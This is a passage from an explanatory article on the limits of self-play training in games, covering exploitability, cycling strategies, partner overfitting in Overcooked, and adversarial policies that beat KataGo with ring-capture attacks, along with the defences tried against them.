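These experiments support a fairly narrow claim about networks that learn a single game from scratch in AlphaZero's style. Zhou and Riis say they didn't set out to prove that such agents can never master Nim. Their network read the heaps in a fixed order, although their order doesn't matter in Nim, and another design might learn faster. Anyone who knows the nim-sum rule can write a perfect Nim player in a few lines of code. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis concludes only that "impressive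 performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

### Rare positions, unfamiliar opponents and changed rules

A situation can be new to an agent for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The position may be legal but rare, like most of the [2,1,…,1] board. The opponent may play in a way that the agent's copies never did. Or someone may change the rules after training.

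In games where both players see everything, such as chess and Nim, an unfamiliar opponent matters only because it leads to unfamiliar positions. An expert knows a best move in every position, so such an opponent would pose no threat to it. A champion might lose if the opponent can steer the game into positions it hasn't learned. People have beaten strong Go programs this way, by building large rings of connected stones.

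In poker, an opponent's habits matter even when the cards and bets are familiar. A large bet means a strong hand if the player never bluffs, but may mean nothing from a frequent bluffer. An agent trained against copies of itself learns what its copies' bets mean and may misread other players' bets, which more practice with rare positions wouldn't fix.

For rare positions, researchers don't have to wait for a curious player to find a weakness, because they can search for one. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a method called MADRID that does this for simulated football. Its target was TiZero, an agent for matches of eleven against eleven. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), the original paper on the method, notes that TiZero learned from scratch through self-play, with a hand-designed series of training tasks and extra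 rewards. MADRID works as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell and each of several comparison agents, keep the worst starting situation found for TiZero so far.
2. Pick one of these stored situations and alter it slightly, for example by moving the ball or some players.
3. Estimate how much better the comparison agent does from there than TiZero. This difference is called regret.
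4. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored for the same cell and comparison agent, replace it. Then repeat.

Regret is a sensible measure here because it filters out hopeless situations. If TiZero concedes from a position where any team would concede, the comparison agent does no better and the regret is low. High regret means another agent handled the situation better, so TiZero made an avoidable mistake. Keeping a separate record for each cell stops the search from returning hundreds of versions of the same weakness.

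Samvelyan ran the search three times and found weaknesses a football fan would recognize, such as players straying offside and poor finishing in front of goal. These weaknesses are evidence that TiZero wasn't an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense. But the search set up the situations that exposed them directly, so those situations may rarely or never arise in a real match. To beat TiZero, an opponent would also have to create one of them.

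When a game's rules change, the right way to play may change too. OpenAI Five's rules changed six days before its matches at The International, when it switched to a normal courier. In two studies from May 2026, Arahan Kujur, an independent researcher, tested a harsher rule change by removing some of a poker agent's legal actions.

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker to choose which actions a victim would lose in versions of Leduc poker, a small game with two rounds of betting. In the largest version, with 40 cards and 5,531 distinct situations for the victim, removing actions at random made the victim lose 0.63 per hand on average. The trained attacker made the victim lose 3.00, or 4.8 times as much, by removing actions where they mattered most.

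It would be easy to read this as another failure to cope with the unfamiliar. But Kujur also varied when the removal began, using ordinary six-card Leduc poker and a simpler learning agent:

| When the victim lost the actions | Victim's average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only after training | −0.58 |
| Partway through, with training continuing | −2.65 |
| From the start of training | −2.71 |

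The victim did much worse with practice under the new rules, because its opponent was practising too and learned to take advantage of the missing actions. This suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. The sudden change accounts for less than a quarter of the total loss, and even a perfect player would probably lose something after giving up useful options.

Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, isolates the opponent's part in this. In Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the first section, one player permanently lost the ability to bet. It could only check (pass without betting) and then fold if the opponent bet, so it had no real decisions left. Its average result fell from −0.04 to −0.93 per hand, close to the worst possible, −1. When it could still decide whether to call or fold when facing a bet,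 it lost only 0.07.

When Kujur stopped all learning at the moment of the change, the player with no decisions left lost 0.14 instead of 0.93. The rules were just as unfavourable, but the opponent never learned to bet every time. When the player got its actions back, its results returned to normal, at about −0.03. Some other games showed no collapse. In Liar's Dice, where players make claims about hidden dice and can challenge each other's, a player who could only challenge still did almost as well as before because it could choose when to do so.

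A player who must always check and then fold will lose every hand to an opponent who always bets, whatever situations came up in training, so the near-total loss in Kuhn poker is poor evidence of a blind spot.

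## Why can an agent keep winning against itself and stay exploitable?

Self-play can fail even when an agent faces no unfamiliar positions. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, but an agent that learns only to beat its latest opponent may still never get better against opponents in general.

### Beating the latest policy

Suppose each new policy is the best response to the one before it. Starting from "always rock", training produces "always paper", then "always scissors", then "always rock" again. The agent's win rate against its previous version would stay at 100%, but each of these policies has an exploitability of 1.

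In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which an agent responds to the average of all past play instead of the latest policy. In the table below, the agent starts with rock and, when two moves are equally good, switches to the one it didn't play last.

| Round | New choice | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
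| 2 | Paper | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 17%, 33%, 50% | 0.17 |
| 9 | Rock | 44%, 22%, 33% | 0.11 |

In round 3, for example, the average so far is half rock and half paper. Paper earns 0.5 against that mixture, scissors earns 0 and rock loses 0.5, so the method plays paper again. With this rule for ties, the average's exploitability after *n* rounds is exactly 1/*n*. With other rules, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. The newest choice, however, still has an exploitability of 1 in every round.

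The first method, best-responding to the latest policy, also plays each option a third of the time on average, but this matches the equilibrium only because of the payoffs in this game. If winning with rock earned 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium would be 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The first method would still cycle evenly through the three options, so its average would be exploitable by 1/3 of a point per round. Fictitious play would approach the new equilibrium.

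Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods by their rule for choosing training opponents. In repeated best response, the opponent is always the last finished policy. In fictitious play, it is any of the *K* finished policies, each with probability 1/*K*. In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, it is always the opponent that is still learning.

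### What the guarantee requires

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. MacQueen and Wright describe a broader guarantee that covers any learning method whose average regret goes to zero. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by using the best single policy in every round.

In a symmetric game like rock-paper-scissors, a learner scores 0 on average against its own copy, so its regret is what the best fixed policy would have earned against all those copies. A best response to the copies' average policy earns the same amount, which is that policy's exploitability. This is why exploitability goes to zero when regret does.

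Deep self-play, meaning self-play with large neural networks, usually breaks several conditions of these results:

- **The responses have to be good.** Fictitious play tolerates small errors, but reinforcement learning tries only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, warn that it may find a policy that beats its training opponents and is still very weak. If the opponent is learning at the same time, many algorithms also lose their guarantee of settling down at all.
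- **The opponents have to represent all past play.** Vanilla self-play uses only the latest copy, and even OpenAI Five met older versions in only a fifth of its games.
- **The average has to do the playing.** In a long game, this means picking one of the past policies at random before each match. Averaging the networks' weights would not do the same thing, and developers normally just use the newest network.
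- **The game has to have two players with opposed interests.** Chess, Go and one-on-one Dota 2 meet this condition, and Dota 2 with two teams roughly does if each team counts as one player.

None of this proves that deep self-play will fail in a given game, only that the guarantees don't cover it.

### Going in circles and forgetting

A neural network changes a little at a time, so it doesn't jump from rock to paper. It can still go in circles, as a simple game from Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, makes clear. In the disc game, every agent is a point inside a circle, and agent v's payoff against agent w is

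φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The agent at the centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium. If the circle has radius 1, an agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre.

Suppose an agent starts at (0.5, 0) and learns by gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each in the direction that most improves its payoff against its current self. That direction is always at a right angle to the line from the centre to the agent, so the agent drifts outwards as it circles. The first step takes it to (0.5, −0.05), where it beats its old self by 0.025. After 63 steps it has gone once around the centre and is about 0.68 away from it. Each version has beaten the one before, but exploitability has risen from 0.5 to 0.68. The final agent beats its last 31 versions and loses to all 32 before those, so it would win every match in a test against only recent versions.

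In the disc game, an agent that beats one half of the circle has to lose to the other half. People often call it forgetting when the agent starts losing to opponents it used to beat, but here the losses come from the structure of the game.

Networks can also forget how to respond to tactics that have stopped coming up, because the same weights control an agent's behaviour in every situation and training on current games can damage those responses. This can produce a cycle even where the game doesn't force one. OpenAI's one-on-one bot stopped baiting its copies once they learned to hold back, so training no longer rewarded holding back. If that skill had faded, baiting would have worked again, but OpenAI didn't report that this happened.

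Training against past versions of the agent, as OpenAI Five did, works well against ordinary forgetting, because one policy can learn to beat both the old tactic and the new one. In a game like the disc game, these older opponents can only push the agent towards a compromise.

### How cyclic are real games?

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, an agent's payoff is its rating minus its opponent's. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies this result to training language models and gives a simple way to calculate the two parts. An agent's rating is its average payoff against everyone, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs.

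Take three versions of an agent, early, middle and late, and let the payoff be the win rate minus 50%:

| Pairing | First agent's win rate | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late against middle | 70% | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Middle against early | 70% | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Late against early | 45% | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The late version's payoffs are +0.20 against the middle version, −0.05 against the early one and 0 against its own copy, which average to a rating of 0.05. The middle version's rating is 0 and the early one's is −0.05. Training has made some progress, but three quarters of each 70% result comes from a favourable match-up. The late version loses to the early one on average, although the two 70% results alone would suggest that it wins easily.

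A cyclic part doesn't always produce an actual cycle. If the late version beat the early one 60% of the time, the cyclic part would still be 0.10, but the late version would beat both of the others. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) therefore uses a different definition, based on whether cycles exist. It places real games on a spectrum from those with no cycle to those in which all the players belong to one.

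Self-play does poorly near the cyclic end. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. With 10 coins and three areas, (2, 5, 3) beats (5, 3, 2), (3, 2, 5) beats (2, 5, 3), and (5, 3, 2) beats (3, 2, 5). Balduzzi and colleagues gave several training methods equal budgets in this game, and self-play's final agent did worst. But when they counted all the agents self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed a method that trains against the average of past agents, so it had evidently found useful policies and then lost them.

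Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games people enjoy are more forgiving of self-play. They compare such games to a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling. Cycles should be largest at middling skill and shrink as players approach perfect play, because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

The proof establishes only that the middle is enormous. It constructs artificial players that use their first moves to identify themselves to each other in code. Each player then looks up whether it should win or lose against that opponent, and plays accordingly. If players can exchange *n* bits before the game is decided, they can form a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, each player can place stones on half the board in any order, which is enough to exchange at least 1,000 bits and so form a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.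 But these players are strange and weak, and we can learn little about strong ones from the proof.

The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments on nine games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues made about 1,000 players from two standard search algorithms, varying how far the players looked ahead and their random choices, and including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into levels:

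1. Find an equilibrium among all the players.
2. Put every player it uses into the top level.
3. Remove those players and repeat with the rest.

A large level contains many different styles that counter one another. In all the real games, the levels were largest in the middle and small but not trivial at the top.

They also simulated training with a group of *k* players. At each step, the weakest available player that beat the group on average replaced the oldest member. Small groups cycled. Above a certain size, which depended on the game, nearly all groups reached the best player. But in Blotto and the disc game, groups of any size kept cycling.

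These results support training against a varied group, but are weaker evidence that strong agents are safe from exploitation. In most of the games, the strongest players were versions of the same search algorithms, so they may have had similar habits and missed each other's weaknesses. The Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and on the full-size board weak programs have beaten superhuman ones.

### Getting used to a training partner

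Agents can also adapt too closely to whoever they train with. Lanctot and colleagues measured this with a test they call joint-policy correlation. They trained several pairs of agents in runs that differed only in their random seeds, then swapped partners. The proportional loss in reward is (D − O) / D, where D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for the swapped pairs.

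The main game was laser tag on a grid. An agent scored a point by hitting another agent twice with its beam, and the agent that was hit returned to a starting place. Agents could see 17 squares ahead but only two behind.

| Game and map | Trained together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
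| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The loss grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw less of what was happening. It was almost zero in the other two games, presumably because an agent can do well in them without predicting its partner.

Unlike in self-play, each pair in this test consisted of two separate networks, not copies of one. Agents from different pairs tagged each other less in total, but the scores combine both players' points, so they don't show whether one agent beat the other. Still, all the agents had the same training and the same rules, so the lost reward must have depended on habits that each pair had developed together.

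### More players and shared interests

When players have opposed interests, an agent often benefits if its opponent plays unexpectedly. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In a competitive game, an agent plans for a human opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent expects to get 8 points with the human's help, but they get 1 because the human makes a mistake. An equilibrium policy protects its player from surprises in the competitive game but not in the cooperative one.

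Adding a third player removes that protection even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. A successful attack transfers one point from the victim to the attacker. If player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out and everyone scores 0. This is an equilibrium, since if only one of them switches to attacking player 0, that player gains a point from player 0 but loses one to the other attacker. But player 0's equilibrium policy doesn't protect it if both switch, because they then gain a point each and player 0 loses two.

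Self-play can also settle on a different equilibrium from the one other players use. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all choose the same number, they score nothing. Otherwise, the two in the majority get half a point each and the third player loses a point. "Everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" are both equilibria. An agent that has learned to choose 0 by playing against its copies loses a point every round against two players who always choose 1, even though they aren't trying to exploit it. If it chose at random, it would still lose half a point per round on average. More self-play wouldn't help, because the agent can learn which number the others use only by observing them.

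Real games have produced similar failures. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a self-play agent for the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy, which did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like players. Agents trained by self-play have nevertheless beaten professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play is safer in games that can nearly be split into separate two-player contests, provided that an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium in each contest. Their experiments suggest that the part of poker that self-play explores has this structure.

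Researchers have studied cooperation most closely in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make onion soup and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, an agent usually played as if all traffic went one way, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

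Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play with one of three kinds of agent. Agents trained with a model of human play scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. Their overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant only after the researchers removed games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, it was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People also learned to work around the agents' habits, which probably made self-play look better than it would have with less patient partners.

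In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) paired self-play agents with one another instead of with people, and questioned whether clashing habits were the problem. They had the agents play together, saved every tenth position, and then trained each agent again from those positions, only with copies of itself.

| Kitchen | With its own copy | With a stranger | With a stranger, after training from the saved positions |
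|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents lost more than half their score when paired with a stranger, and training on the extra positions recovered most of it. Much of the loss therefore came from positions the agents had never seen. Even a partner with the same plan could put an agent in such a position by taking a slightly different route.

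Gessler and colleagues then designed harder kitchens in which the cooks can't see everything and have to interpret each other's actions. Training from a wider range of positions helped much less in these kitchens. In one ring-shaped version, self-play agents scored 164 with copies of themselves and −12 with strangers. With the wider range of positions, they scored 165 and −16.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent on many different kitchens might force it to learn habits that others could follow. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that this helps but isn't enough in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). Some self-play agents trained on many kitchens still preferred to go clockwise, and others anticlockwise. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way coped well with new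 goal locations but not with new partners. When both the goal locations and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied set of partners.

Learning from games against oneself doesn't always produce private habits, however. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that would work with unknown partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself. In the ring-shaped kitchen where self-play agents scored 164 and −12, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 152 with themselves and 150 with programs from separate runs. Those partners came from the same model and may have shared its preferences, but Chirra and colleagues also found that programs by different companies' models worked well together. The programs probably coordinated better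 than the self-play agents because the models aimed for choices a stranger would understand, whereas ordinary self-play rewards any habit that works with a copy.

### Training against one fixed opponent

Self-play can still produce much more robust agents than training against a single opponent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) compared the two using simulated robot arms that play air hockey. One agent trained only against a baseline program supplied by competition organisers. The other trained against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents, which included the baseline and earlier agents with balanced, aggressive and defensive styles. The pool gained a new copy of the learner every 1,000 episodes.

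| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained only on the baseline, against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent, against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Agent trained only on the baseline, against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The first agent was much better at exploiting the baseline's mistakes, but it performed poorly against an opponent it hadn't trained with. The self-play agent won both its matches, including one against an opponent it hadn't trained with either. The variety of the pool may explain part of this success, since Orsula didn't test an agent that trained only against its latest copy. The scores also don't measure the self-play agent's exploitability.

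## Can weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

An attacker trained against a frozen agent sometimes wins by provoking mistakes from that agent rather than by playing well in general. Researchers call such an attacker an adversarial policy. Adversarial policies have beaten Go programs that even the best humans almost never beat, although amateurs can beat these policies.

### Robots that win by falling over

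In an early example, *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents. The robots had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained against one frozen robot for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value.

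| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but nearly unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary therefore won through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

The attacker had learned postures that made this particular network fail. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failures, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1% of the time. The flaw is narrower than the Melee agent's, which a player exposed just by crouching.

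The attack also had limits. In a sumo match, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents did. The attack was much less successful against four-legged robots, which observe fewer joint positions.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first had. It won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, so retraining had at least forced the adversary to make contact.

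These robots were clumsy to begin with, and a more capable agent might have been much harder to fool.

### Building an attacker for KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a weak opponent could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. David Wu created KataGo, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

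In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the group from the board. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

The attack works like this:

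1. Freeze KataGo, and give the attacker a small network with random weights. It has 6 blocks of layers, whereas KataGo's has 40.
2. Play the attacker against KataGo, and train it only on its own moves. It should learn to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
3. Change the attacker's search. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy. Here, whenever the search reaches KataGo's turn, it takes the reply from KataGo's network instead.
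4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Move to a stronger version once the attacker wins often enough, then let KataGo search more and more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights. The attacker's prediction in step 3 is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Simulating KataGo's search would be more accurate, but it would multiply the compute needed for each prediction by the number of visits KataGo uses.

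Step 4 matters because an attacker that loses every game has little to learn from. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent trained on 50,000 batches of data but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never beat these later versions by chance and so had no success to build on. The later versions weren't especially strong chess players, so the failed attack is weak evidence that they were hard to exploit.

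Training the final attacker against KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,900 GPU-days, so the attack used about 14% as much computation. It also needed about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### Winning by passing

The first attacker took far less compute to train, at 20 GPU-days. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional.

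The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was strong enough to capture them easily. KataGo passed instead, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, a player gets no points for an empty area that also borders enemy stones, so KataGo got no points for most of its territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. Its network typically predicted a win by about 135 points just before KataGo lost by about 86.

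Many Go players would object that KataGo had really won. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that standard the attacker would lose badly. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules its trainers had used and its settings specified, with all the optional features for human-style scoring switched off. Wu estimated that very similar rules had applied in between a few percent and 20% of KataGo's training games.

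The researchers' answer is correct, but the result is a poor test of whether a weak player can outplay a superhuman one. The attack depends on KataGo passing too early, which a little search prevents. The attacker won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and none when it used 32. An earlier KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. It appears to have made the same mistake, because random play stopped working once the researchers restricted KataGo's passing.

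The same objection applies to the first Go results of Timbers and colleagues, from 2020. Their attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero by steering it to a nearly full board, where it passed with dead stones still in place while predicting a certain win. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2022 version of that work reports a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero's strength with 800 visits was somewhere between that of a top-300 human and slightly superhuman.

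Wang's team forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was completely safe. The passing attacker then lost every game. The team trained a new attacker from scratch against this restricted version.

(The restriction created a small weakness of its own. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. One attacker learned to set up such corners, and it beat the restricted KataGo but not the normal one.)

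### A ring of stones

The new attacker found a different way to win, now known as the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. Here is a simplified example, in which X is KataGo, O is the attacker and dots are empty points:

```
. O O . O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The ring of sixteen X stones has one liberty left, the empty point in the top row. If it is the attacker's turn, the attacker can capture the entire ring by playing there. If it is KataGo's turn, it can play in the centre instead, which is the last liberty of the eight O stones inside. This captures them and gives the ring plenty of new liberties.

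In real games the ring is larger and less regular. Wang and colleagues describe one game move by move:

1. The attacker opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%. A strong human would judge the position the same way.
2. From move 20, the attacker builds a small group in one quarter of the board. It looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it.
3. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones, which by now form a ring.
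4. KataGo ignores the threat. Until move 189 it could save the ring with an easy move, and would then win by a wide margin.
5. After move 189, nothing can save the ring. The attacker captures it and wins.

A person who has played Go for a few months might well find the saving move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

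The shape of the ring seems to confuse the network. The researchers changed the colour of one or two stones in several positions, which broke the ring without changing the best move or the fate of any group. KataGo's evaluation of some of these positions changed dramatically. Two or three groups of units in one of the network's later layers responded very differently to the intact and broken rings, and training on ring positions afterwards changed the same units.

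Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare. Self-play would rarely produce fights over such groups, since neither copy of the program has learned to aim for them.

### More search helps, but not enough

The attacker, with 600 visits per move, got these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing restricted? | Games | Attacker's wins |
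|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true figure in the last row could easily be 60% or 80%, but even 60% would be very surprising for an opponent this weak.

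KataGo's search goes wrong for the reason described earlier for Nim. The network rates the ring as safe, so the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring. The search corrects the error only if it happens to read all the way to the capture.

More search visits make KataGo more likely to find a winning move before it is trapped. The researchers picked ten lost games and went back to KataGo's last chance to win each of them. With its original 1,600 visits it chose a losing move every time, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But attackers that trained against more search set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, about six moves passed between its last chance and the capture, compared with about eight in games against 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a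 losing move with a billion visits.

The cyclic attack worked only on boards of 12×12 or larger, so the 3×3 board in the spinning-top experiment was far too small to reveal it.

### Other programs, and people

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and its search modeled its opponent as KataGo. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an ordinary player of its strength would expect to win none.

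People did much better, because they could adapt the idea to the program they were playing. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also beat it after letting it place nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would essentially never let a human professional lose. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

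The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it was rated at about beginner level. The test was slightly unfair to the attacker because its search still modeled its human opponents as KataGo, but there is little sign that a more accurate model would have made it a good player.

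An amateur therefore beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally. An early version of KataGo was far weaker than the latest one but resisted the finished attack better. Wang's team suspect that the early network made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to protect it from the attack.

By Zhou and Riis's definitions, KataGo is not an expert, because it doesn't play correctly in every position, or even a champion, because it can lose from the normal starting position. But its flaw is hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it this way before. The Melee agent's weakness was easy to find and exploit, while KataGo's became easy to exploit only after a machine had found it.

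### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined the resulting networks and tried two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

Wu selected ring positions from the attacker's games, added variations by hand, and had KataGo begin 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in more examples. The original attacker had won all 50 of its games against the last network from before this change, playing with 200 visits. Five months later, the attacker won 6% of its games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games against KataGo with search.

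Wang's team trained the attacker further against the new network, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but slightly differently. Tseng and colleagues did the same with the strongest network of December 2023, and their attacker won 65% of games. Wu added positions from that attack to the training in February 2024, which cut that attacker's win rate to 3%. Tseng's team trained another attacker against the network of May 2024, and it won 75% of games with larger, more oblong rings.

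One attacker found a different strategy, which the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one, but the attacker has set up the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which Go forbids. A group of the attacker's stones that looked dead then survives, and KataGo loses. The mistake is strange because KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did worse as KataGo searched more, and it won none of 200 games after Wu added it to the training.

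The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds, without relying on hand-picked positions. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained until it could win again or had used up its budget for the round.

Given enough search, each defended version soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The defended versions became somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the last one lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo with equal search. The ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the last version when that version used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. All the attackers used rings that differed mainly in size and in the group inside, and a human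 who knew how to stop one attacker could stop the others.

The ninth attacker had been trained alongside the defender in every round, which might have given it an unfair advantage. So Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker that had seen none of the earlier rounds, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet settled on ring attacks. It also developed a ring attack, and won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits. After nine rounds of training, the defender still had a weakness to ring attacks that a new attacker could find.

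KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer.

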